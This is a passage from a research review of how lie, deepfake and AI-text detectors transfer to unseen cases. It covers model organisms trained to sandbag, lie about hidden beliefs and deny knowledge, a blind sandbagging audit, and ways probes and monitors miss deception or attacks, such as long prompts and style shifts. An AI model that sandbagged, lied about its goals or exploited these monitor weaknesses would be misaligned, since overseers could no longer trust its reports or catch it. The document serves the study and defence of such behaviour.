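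If the trace were identical for every input, it would add a constant to all of a probe's scores for that model. This wouldn't help separate the model's lies from its honest answers, but it could make a threshold set on the original model far too high or too low. If the lies came from a model organism and the honest answers from an ordinary model, a detector could also separate them by the trace alone, so same-model controls matter here too.

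Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. It also somewhat weakened the intended training, most clearly in a small Llama model, which learned fewer of the false facts. Making a model organism more realistic can therefore weaken the flaw it is meant to demonstrate.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Without special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 31 of 160 questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on one and four questions.

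The researchers therefore trained 13 organisms of their own from those two Qwen models. They wrote instructions for a hidden behaviour, collected a model's responses to them, and had another model make small corrections. Then they fine-tuned the original model on the responses with the instructions removed. Some organisms sandbag on mathematics questions in English and some invent academic citations. Others assume that every user is a woman, or that every user is a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.

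These models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. That reasoning was part of the training data, so it could have been another reflex. To check, the researchers gave some of the organisms unfamiliar tasks that depended on the belief indirectly. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60 percent of such tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78 percent. The mathematics organisms reasoned about sandbagging on 94 percent of unfamiliar problems.

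For comparison, 31 ordinary models answered trivia questions after prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. The table compares median scores on these prompted lies with median scores on the trained ones:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
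| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "did you lie?" probe's score may have fallen further than these medians suggest. Cooney and colleagues describe the prompted scores as coming from the same underlying models, but their detailed results list 0.93 and 0.88 for this probe on the two Qwen models.

Part of the failure comes from the threshold. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. If the scores for lies and honest answers formed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The "did you lie?" probe came close to that. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because its threshold, set on everyday instructions, separated the two poorly.

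### Did fine-tuning cause the drop?

The trained lies differ from the trivia lies in both subject and origin. To separate these two differences, Cooney and colleagues put the instructions about the user's gender into the prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model, which then told the same kind of lie without fine-tuning.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the unrelated-questions method both had balanced accuracies of about 0.5 on these prompted lies, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 but did worse on the models trained to tell the same lies, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the drop.

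The reason fine-tuning mattered is less clear. The researchers fitted a new probe to each organism, so the probes didn't fail simply because training had changed the activations. However, the prompted model was instructed to deny its knowledge, and the probe had learned from lies that followed similar instructions. The probe may have partly detected the instruction, which is missing from the fine-tuned model's prompt.

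### Why the judge did better

The judge that reads the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, the best of the four detectors. The design gave it an advantage, because the researchers had discarded every lie whose reasoning didn't reveal the model's belief.

The judge depends heavily on that reasoning to detect prompted lies. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that don't reason in writing. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, has the same score on an index of general capability as Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model on which the judge reached 0.85.

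Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that any test of this kind is circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need some way to detect the lie, so the team's collection contains only lies that at least one method can find. They conclude that current detectors might serve as one clue among many in an audit, but can't support claims such as "this model has no hidden goal" with 95 percent confidence.

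### A blind audit for sandbagging

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were lying and about what, but auditors of an unfamiliar model don't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) simulated that situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests of ability and three that were benign. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were.

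The red team trained the sandbaggers to make the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes. It could restore their full performance with a secret cue, which proved they were underperforming. It also gave three of the five models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging:

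| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. With only five models, this is weak evidence that the team did worse than chance, since someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 percent of the time. The percentages the team gave also overstate its confidence, because to win it had to give at least 90 percent to every sandbagger.

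The team had reasons for its false alarms. An automated reviewer noticed that Baobab scored 49.9 percent on a set of science questions and suggested that it was aiming for a score that would look unremarkable. Yew was a copy of a small model the team already knew to be benign, with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look larger, so the team expected better answers and mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

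### What the probes found

The blue team followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, training probes on true and false statements made under instructions to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, which correctly suggested sandbagging, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the probe scores fell when they used the secret cue to restore Cedar's performance.

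The team had some reason to be cautious. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple also looked suspicious at first, but only because the team had compared it with a small sample of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger, more varied sample. In tic-tac-toe, the probes gave Cedar's good moves higher deception scores than its deliberate blunders.

The team did catch one faulty probe by instructing each model to sandbag and checking whether its probe scores rose. Oak's scores didn't rise, so the team ignored that probe. Later analysis confirmed that the probe could not detect Oak's real sandbagging.

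Fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer to a test was the most useful method. Cedar improved sharply, which showed that it was sandbagging. Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time to try the method there. Fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. But benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

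The result depends heavily on how well the models hide. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and cleared all three benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report an even better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Anthropic had trained three models to sabotage it, but had not trained them to conceal this. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models.

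### Aletheia's Quest

A contest in the summer of 2026 gave lie detectors a larger blind test. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams had created the datasets in advance, and the final ranking would use average AUROC on hidden test sets. The call for those teams, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), requested on-policy lies and raised the question of how much access to a model's internals adds. As in the blind contests for video, the entrants never saw the final test data.

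EleutherAI (2026), a research group that competed, described the month from a participant's point of view. Nineteen teams submitted detectors. During the contest, they received scores on two validation sets called Iris and Notus, each with lies from three families of models. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, without internals | 0.95–0.97 | 0.53–0.61 |
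| Organisers' three activation probes | 0.34–0.99 | 0.46–0.71 |
| EleutherAI, without internals | 0.96–0.98 | 0.86–0.92 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 |

The organisers' judge was already nearly perfect on Iris before the contest began, but it performed close to chance on Notus. It would have seemed dependable if tested on Iris alone. The probes' performance varied even within Iris, where one scored 0.989 on Qwen's lies and 0.479 on Nemotron's.

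Access to internals raised EleutherAI's average AUROC only from 0.926 to 0.945. The team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 without internals and 0.97 with them. These are validation scores, and because submissions were allowed every 30 minutes, teams may have tuned their detectors to the two validation sets. EleutherAI published its account before the organisers announced the hidden-test results.

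EleutherAI's detector is largely a fact-checker. A small judge model answers the question itself, lists the claims in the other model's reply, and then classifies the reply as deceptive or not. This works if the lies are false statements about the world and the judge can answer the question correctly. It would be less useful for lies about the other model's goals.

EleutherAI tested judge models in a controlled experiment where the wording of a reply could not reveal whether it was a lie. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, then gave every question the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie only for the questions that Gemma could answer. Three judges still distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether the judge model could answer the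 question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's, a shortcut that would fail if Gemma had learned different facts.

EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on a broader set of 28 datasets. Each probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset. The group's final entry used only one probe, and only when a transcript involved software tools and contained no claim that the judge could check.

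The contest defined a lie as any statement the model believes to be false. EleutherAI objects that this definition includes cases where nobody is misled. In one example from an earlier dataset with the same definition, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

### Are real schemers easier or harder to catch?

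The models in all these tests differ from real schemers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Some differences make the model organisms easier to catch. Narrow training can leave a strong trace, and researchers prefer lies they can verify. The red team in the sandbagging audit wasn't allowed to train its models against probes, and Cooney and colleagues didn't train theirs against any detector. A real schemer might also recognise a lie-detector test and behave differently.

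Other differences make model organisms harder to catch. A schemer that works out when to sandbag may reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas the audit's sandbaggers had learned to underperform without such reasoning. Taylor and colleagues doubt that their models think of themselves as sandbagging. If they don't, a deception probe has little to detect, and its failure is weaker evidence of how it would do on a model that deceives knowingly.

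The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what researchers know about each model's beliefs. If a detector misses a lie by one of the gender organisms, that is a fairly clear failure, because the belief the model lies about also affects how it translates French. Missing a sandbagger that may be acting only on reflex is more ambiguous. High scores on either kind of model are weak evidence that a detector would catch real schemers, which may not leave the same traces.

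This uncertainty about beliefs matters much less for false alarms. Baobab and Yew were benign whatever the sandbaggers believed, yet the blue team rated each more than 90 percent likely to be sandbagging. The red team had chosen Baobab's quirks to cause confusion, but Yew simply answered like the small model it was.

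## Detectors in everyday use

An editor checking a video, a teacher checking an essay and a company monitoring its chatbot don't know in advance which items are fake, machine-written or dishonest. So they can't calculate how many of these their detector misses, and mostly have to judge it by what it flags.

### Why counting alarms doesn't reveal a failure

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 items is positive and the detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent. The 999 negatives then cause about 10 false alarms, however good the detector is at finding positives. The table shows what happens on average, per 1,000 items, if a new generator cuts the detection rate from 80 to 20 percent:

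| Positives caught | True alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 2% |

The detector now misses four times as many positives, but the number of alarms falls by only about 6 percent. A rise in the false positive rate from 1 to 1.06 percent would cancel out that drop.

Reviewing the alarms is more informative than counting them, because the share that are correct drops from 7 to 2 percent when the detection rate falls from 80 to 20 percent. Noticing this drop reliably takes roughly a hundred reviewed alarms, and the share would also fall if positives became rarer. Searching for missed items takes much longer, because only about 1 in 4,900 unflagged items is positive at 80 percent detection and 1 in 1,200 at 20 percent.

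The failure is easier to see when false alarms are very rare. At a false positive rate of 0.02 percent, the same drop in detection would cut alarms from 1 to 0.4 per 1,000 items.

### Deepfakes that people came across

Two studies tested detectors on media that people had found online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took most of its items from TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit website where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit suspicious media for checking. Others came from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Among the images and videos, the researchers kept only those with realistic faces.

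In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of mostly American political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. The fakes include memes and crude edits, so the test included some items that detectors built for AI-generated faces were not designed to judge.

The table gives the AUROCs from both studies:

| Collection and detectors | Images | Videos |
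|---|---|---|
| TrueMedia and X: free research detectors | 0.52–0.56 | 0.50–0.63 |
| TrueMedia and X: best commercial detector | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Political: free research detectors | 0.30–0.75 | 0.51–0.74 |
| Political: commercial detectors | 0.39–0.96 | 0.45–0.78 |
| Political: free models that answer questions about images | 0.54–0.74 | 0.27–0.52 |
| Political: paid models of the same kind | 0.65–0.97 | 0.72–0.85 |

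The free research detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on the datasets their developers had used. The best paid tools did much better than the free ones on real-world deepfakes, especially images, but paid tools varied widely in quality. Of the nine commercial image detectors in the political test, four had AUROCs above 0.94 and one had an AUROC below 0.4.

GPT-5 has the highest score for political images, 0.97. Lin and colleagues note that many paid models can search the web. GPT-5 may therefore have found articles exposing some of the better-known fakes, which would not help it detect a new fake.

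A detector with a good AUROC did not always classify videos well. Hive Moderation had the highest AUROC of the three commercial video detectors, 0.78, but it missed 66 percent of the fake videos. It appears from the published figures to have wrongly flagged only 3 of the 32 genuine ones, although Lin and colleagues describe it as tending to call real videos fake. A lower threshold might have helped, but users have no labelled examples to help them choose one.

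Accuracy was also misleading because about 86 percent of the political images and 82 percent of the videos were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have been right that often. Only four of the nine commercial image detectors, and none of the three video detectors, beat that program. With so few genuine items, the false positive rates are very uncertain. Reality Defender, the most accurate image detector, flagged 4 of 32 genuine images, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 29 percent.

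### New generators or altered copies?

Fakes on social media can differ from laboratory fakes in the program that made them and in what has happened to the files since. Chandra and colleagues found evidence that new generators make detectors less accurate. Two free video detectors were 21 percent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on the others. After the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on 60 percent of the videos, including some diffusion videos, the gap on the remaining videos shrank to 5 percent.

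Errors on unfamiliar kinds of manipulation were harder to fix. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 31 percent lower on videos where only some of the faces were fake than on other videos, and it was still 17 percent lower afterwards. Fine-tuned speech detectors also missed many more fakes when there was music in the background.

Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred or rotated files, or changed their colours or brightness, and found that most of the free research detectors' AUROCs changed by less than 10 percent. But the files had already been through social media sites, which usually shrink and compress uploads, so the test measured only the effect of *further* processing. Detectors that barely beat guessing also can't get much worse. In the SAFE contest, the top teams' detectors did clearly worse when the organisers compressed the videos themselves. Neither study of real deepfakes measured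 the effect of cropping.

Better training data may explain much of the advantage of commercial detectors. Fine-tuning raised the AUROCs of three free detectors of fake speech from 0.43–0.58 to 0.88–0.92, close to the best commercial detector's 0.93. However, the fine-tuning and test items came from the same collection, so this did not test the detectors on unseen generators. The speech labels also favour commercial detectors. When a recording's source didn't establish whether it was real, the researchers labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

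### Two text detectors that fell short

OpenAI released a free detector of AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26 percent of the AI text in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human text. At those rates, if AI wrote a tenth of the essays a teacher checked, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. OpenAI warned that such classifiers can be extremely confident in wrong answers about text unlike their training data.

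In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado, a company that sold a detector for kinds of text the detector had not been trained on. Workado had charged 49 dollars a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

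Workado had taken a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado had not run its own tests. The 98.3 percent figure came from the students' tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model caught 53.2 percent of the AI text.

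The FTC's description of the product as "no better than a coin toss" fits only the share of AI text it caught. If both figures come from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of the human text, whereas a coin would flag half. The model would then have failed mainly by labelling unfamiliar AI text as human, much as many image detectors label images from new generators as real.

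In August 2025, the FTC approved the final order, which bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), that evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters because a test result can go out of date when a new language model appears.

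### Better commercial detectors, and the next model

Commercial text detectors are now much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages from each of four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The human passages included news, reviews, novels and résumés, and all dated from before 2020, so the researchers could be sure no chatbot had written them.

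Pangram, the best detector tested, had an AUROC of at least 0.997 for every combination of genre and model. It made almost no errors on medium and long passages and was the only one that could keep its false positive rate to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. A free classifier trained on GPT-2's output had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.78.

The test shows that a detector can be reliable on widely used models, but it cannot show how well one handles an unseen generator, because Pangram's developers may have trained on text from the same models. Jabarian and Imas do not expect their results to last and recommend regular audits. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test on newer models, in which Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With samples of that size, the true error rates could still be as high as about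 1.5 percent.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found much more uneven results. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 to their key points, then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02 percent. But the share of AI-written abstracts it missed ranged from 6.5 percent for GPT-5 to 79.8 percent for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study.

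A model's age did not reliably predict how often Pangram missed its text. Pangram missed 45 percent of the rewrites in the health sciences and 27 percent in the social sciences. The type of text may help to explain why Pangram did so much better in Jabarian and Imas's test, which contained no scientific writing. Detectors in Epoch AI's style test also missed far more imitations of scientific writing than of fiction.

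Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test what happens when a journal updates its detector only after a new model comes out. They trained each detector on a company's earlier models, set the threshold for 1 percent false positives, and tested it on that company's next model. The detectors caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27 percent from GPT-5 and 4 percent from Muse-Glimmer. A long run of good results doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on the next release. Their detectors and Pangram also had trouble with different models, since Pangram missed GPT-5's rewrites least often.

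Vendors also update their products, which limits how long an audit stays relevant. Pangram retired the version tested in this study on September 30, 2026, before the results came out. *SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces rival detectors, tested the newer Pangram 4 on mathematical writing by the newly released GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram labelled at most a quarter of the passages as AI-written or mixed, including 11 percent of the proofs by GPT-6.

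### Activation monitors in production

AI companies already use activation probes to monitor their products, but the published work mostly concerns misuse by users, not deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes the company now runs on public versions of Gemini. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe takes far less extra computation than having a second language model read every prompt.

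The shift from short to long prompts was especially damaging. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. It then hid attack requests among whole collections of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
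| Linear, highest running average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens in a row | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over all tokens fails because it dilutes the signal. If a request for an attack takes up 100 of a prompt's 900,000 tokens, those tokens carry only about 0.01 percent of the weight in the average. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a long prompt gives harmless tokens many more chances to score high. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

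The running-average method came from Anthropic's research on misuse probes. It caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The DeepMind team selected the probe in the last row, a more complex design that weights the tokens within each window. It still missed 26 percent of attacks that built up over several turns and 42 percent of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

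Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on a separate set of short prompts. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Lowering the threshold was therefore worthwhile only if it caught more than 10 additional percentage points of attacks for each additional point of false alarms. When comparing probes, they gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2 because they considered occasional errors on these questions acceptable.

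These weights make sense because attacks are rare. The selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12 percent of its alarms would be correct. The team therefore also tested a system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Passing 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than using the probe or the model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

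A reviewer can judge whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack by reading it, but often can't tell whether a model's response is a lie in the same way. Success at detecting misuse therefore doesn't show that a deception probe would work in production.

Anthropic has developed tools that translate a model's activations into readable text, which it says make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company runs monitors based on these tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

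### Missed items and uncertain labels

False alarms are more likely to be reported than misses, because people who benefit from a miss have a reason to keep quiet. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, used Pangram to screen papers for one of its 2026 tracks. It decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent of the total, and to request evidence of substantial human work for 123 others. Authors who receive such a request can dispute the result, but nobody will appeal a decision to pass an AI-written paper.

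Collections of deepfakes found in circulation have a similar gap. Somebody has to suspect an item before it is added, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing. Researchers also leave out items they can't label with confidence, and these may be among the hardest for detectors.

Documents written before AI tools were common can show how often a detector flags human writing by mistake, but not how often it misses AI writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56 percent of applicants. The low rate in the earlier cycles suggests that most of the 2025 flags are correct. But the researchers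 don't know which of the unflagged applicants used AI, so they can't calculate the miss rate, and they think 56 percent is probably an underestimate.

False alarms are harder to measure on recent writing because some of the writers may have used AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9 percent. The later figures are therefore not false positive rates.

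Experts sometimes disagree about labels. The head of Chandra and colleagues' labelling team rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with the original label on 7 to 9 percent of them, depending on the medium. Most disagreements were about whether there was enough evidence to decide. Lin and colleagues point out that some items have no obvious label, such as a genuine news broadcast that shows a deepfake.

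Researchers have a large supply of text they know is human because it was written before ChatGPT. Companies that monitor chatbots for deception have no comparable archive of answers from a time when they could be sure their models were honest.

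## Trials of methods meant to transfer better

Most attempts to make detectors transfer better address one of the causes already described: shortcuts in the training data, a strong trace that crowds out weaker ones, or training data from too few generators. Two other approaches replace the single fixed detector, either with a separate detector for each kind of fake or lie or with one that is updated after release. A reported gain is good evidence of transfer only if it comes from a test on unseen generators, and many published trials only partly meet this condition.

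### Training fakes made from genuine photos

One way to remove shortcuts is to make every training fake from a genuine photo, so that both have the same subject and size. B-Free's developers did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They gave the model's editing tool a photo and an empty mask, which made it regenerate the whole picture with the same content. They also used the tool to replace an object in the photo, and restored the original background in some of these versions. According to *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, this produced six fakes for each of 51,517 photos. The developers then fine-tuned DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, on the results.

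They also trained the same network on other kinds of fake. The table gives average scores over ten test sets:

| Training fakes | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from a description of each photo | 0.935 | 62% |
| Photos passed through an autoencoder | 0.946 | 81% |
| Photos regenerated by Stable Diffusion | 0.947 | 81% |
| Regenerated photos and versions with replaced objects | 0.980 | 92% |
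| The same, with more varied edits and added noise, scaling and cut-outs | 0.993 | 96% |

Switching from described to regenerated photos hardly changed the AUROC but raised balanced accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. Pairing therefore helped mainly by making the usual 0.5 threshold work on new sources. The edited versions improved both scores.

B-Free was trained on no images from the named test generators, which include Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Flux. But its developers compared versions of the method on the same ten test sets they then used to compare it with other detectors. On those sets, its balanced accuracy was 20.7 points higher than the next best detector's. On three further collections, it averaged 90.4 percent and its lead shrank to 6.5 points. The developers expect it to fail on any future generator that makes images in a completely different way.

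Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that pairing can introduce a new shortcut. Many genuine photos have lost fine detail to JPEG compression, and an autoencoder's output tends to contain more of it. A detector called SAFE flagged 93 percent of photos that had only passed through an autoencoder, but far fewer after the researchers removed some of the finest detail. Their method, DDA, is designed to remove this difference from the training data:

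1. Pass a genuine photo through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Replace the finest detail in the copy with the finest detail from the original.
3. Blend in a random amount of the original photo, and label the result as fake.

Chen and colleagues compared this with a detector trained on the output of step 1 alone. The extra steps raised balanced accuracy from 86 to 96 percent on GenImage and from 85 to 95 percent on Synthbuster. On EvalGEN, which contains only fakes from newer generators, the share caught rose from 84 to 94 percent. Accuracy was lowest on Chameleon, a collection of images from the internet, where it rose from 63 to 74 percent.

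### A detector of autoencoders

Chen and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of pictures that differ only because one passed through an autoencoder, so the detector can learn only the autoencoder's trace. The method is meant to transfer because most diffusion generators finish with a similar decoder. But decoders differ, and the detector caught at least 98 percent of photos that had passed through the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder or three others, but only 74 percent of those from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder.

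The problem is larger for generators without this kind of decoder. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested DDA on nine GANs and nine other generators, mostly diffusion models. They then added a second kind of paired fake, made by shrinking each photo and enlarging it again with SRGAN, a GAN that sharpens small images.

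Simply mixing the two kinds of fake gave disappointing results. On several test sets, the mixed detector did worse than a detector trained on the more suitable kind alone. Li and colleagues therefore trained one detector on each kind, froze both, and trained a small network to combine their internal features. The table gives balanced accuracy with two generations of the underlying vision network:

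| Detector | Network | GANs | Other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | DINOv2 | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Two combined detectors | DINOv2 | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| DDA | DINOv3 | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Two combined detectors | DINOv3 | 94.1% | 95.1% |

Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 improved DDA on GANs by 16.7 points, almost as much as adding the second detector did, so the narrow training data can't be the only reason for DDA's low score. DINOv3 may provide better features, or its pretraining data may have included generated images.

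None of the 18 test generators supplied training images. But Li and colleagues chose a GAN as the second source to cover traces that earlier methods had missed, so good results on GANs don't show how the detector would handle a kind of generator that nobody had planned for. The addition also lowered detection on EvalGEN. With DINOv2, the combined detector caught 93.8 percent of the fakes in that set, compared with 97.2 percent for DDA in the same study.

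### Lies in different styles

Pairing removes shortcuts only if the paired examples differ in nothing but the property of interest, which is hard to arrange for lies. For example, Natarajan and colleagues paired identical factual statements, but the instructions before them differed, since one was to be honest and the other was to deceive.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied the style of the training data. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary questions that Gemma 3 models answered under instructions to be honest or to lie. When Kumar introduced eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probes reached 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

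These styles were new to the probes, but the kind of lie was not, and probes in the same study still failed to transfer between kinds of deception. The varied styles may only have made the probes better at recognising an instruction to lie. Models told to lie still answered an estimated 29 to 41 percent of the questions correctly, and these answers were labelled as lies because the labels came from the instructions. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC must therefore have ranked most of those correct answers as lies.

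### Letting the detector learn less

Other remedies restrict what a detector can learn, so that a strong trace has less influence. Ojha, Li and Lee found that a network trained on ProGAN images treated anything without ProGAN's trace as real, so in 2023 they left CLIP's general-purpose features unchanged and fitted only a linear layer to them. This prevents the features from specialising in ProGAN's trace, although the linear layer can still favour features that separate ProGAN images from real photos.

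This was a clear improvement at the time, and it worked on some diffusion models not used in training. It has been less reliable on newer generators. In B-Free's main comparison, the detector's balanced accuracy was 91 percent on Adobe Firefly, 47 percent on DALL-E 3 and 48 percent on Flux, with an average of 62 percent.

Frozen features may also work badly with paired data. When B-Free's developers froze DINOv2 and trained only a final linear layer, balanced accuracy was 68.5 percent, compared with 95.2 percent when they fine-tuned the whole network on the same pictures. They suggest that DINOv2's last layer mostly represents what a picture shows. Regenerated photos show the same thing as the originals, so the useful differences are in fine detail that this layer may discard.

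Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, built GenD, a detector for altered faces, by fine-tuning only 0.03 percent of a pretrained network's parameters, mainly those that rescale and shift the numbers in each layer. Fine-tuning all the parameters led to rapid overfitting. Even a very restricted update to every weight matrix produced an AUROC of 0.9999 on the training data after two passes, without improving the validation score.

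Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector, GenD, on FaceForensics++, where each fake is an altered copy of a real video, and tested it on 14 other collections from 2019 to 2025. GenD had a higher average AUROC than two other recent detectors, but improved only slightly on the best published results. One version had an AUROC of 0.960 on Celeb-DF-v2, where the previous best was 0.957, and 0.871 on the Deepfake Detection Challenge, where the previous best was 0.872.

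Four of the 14 collections were not strictly unseen, because the researchers tuned GenD on validation data that included other videos from them. GenD transferred well between face-altering programs but not to the fully generated videos in DF26, where its AUROC was only about 0.70.

### Choosing which directions a probe can use

For probes, the closest equivalent is Yoo and Skapars's method, which restricts the directions in the activations that a probe can use. On insider trading, letting a language model choose 19 directions from descriptions achieved 78 percent of the gain from choosing them with labelled examples. On sandbagging, it achieved only 25 percent.

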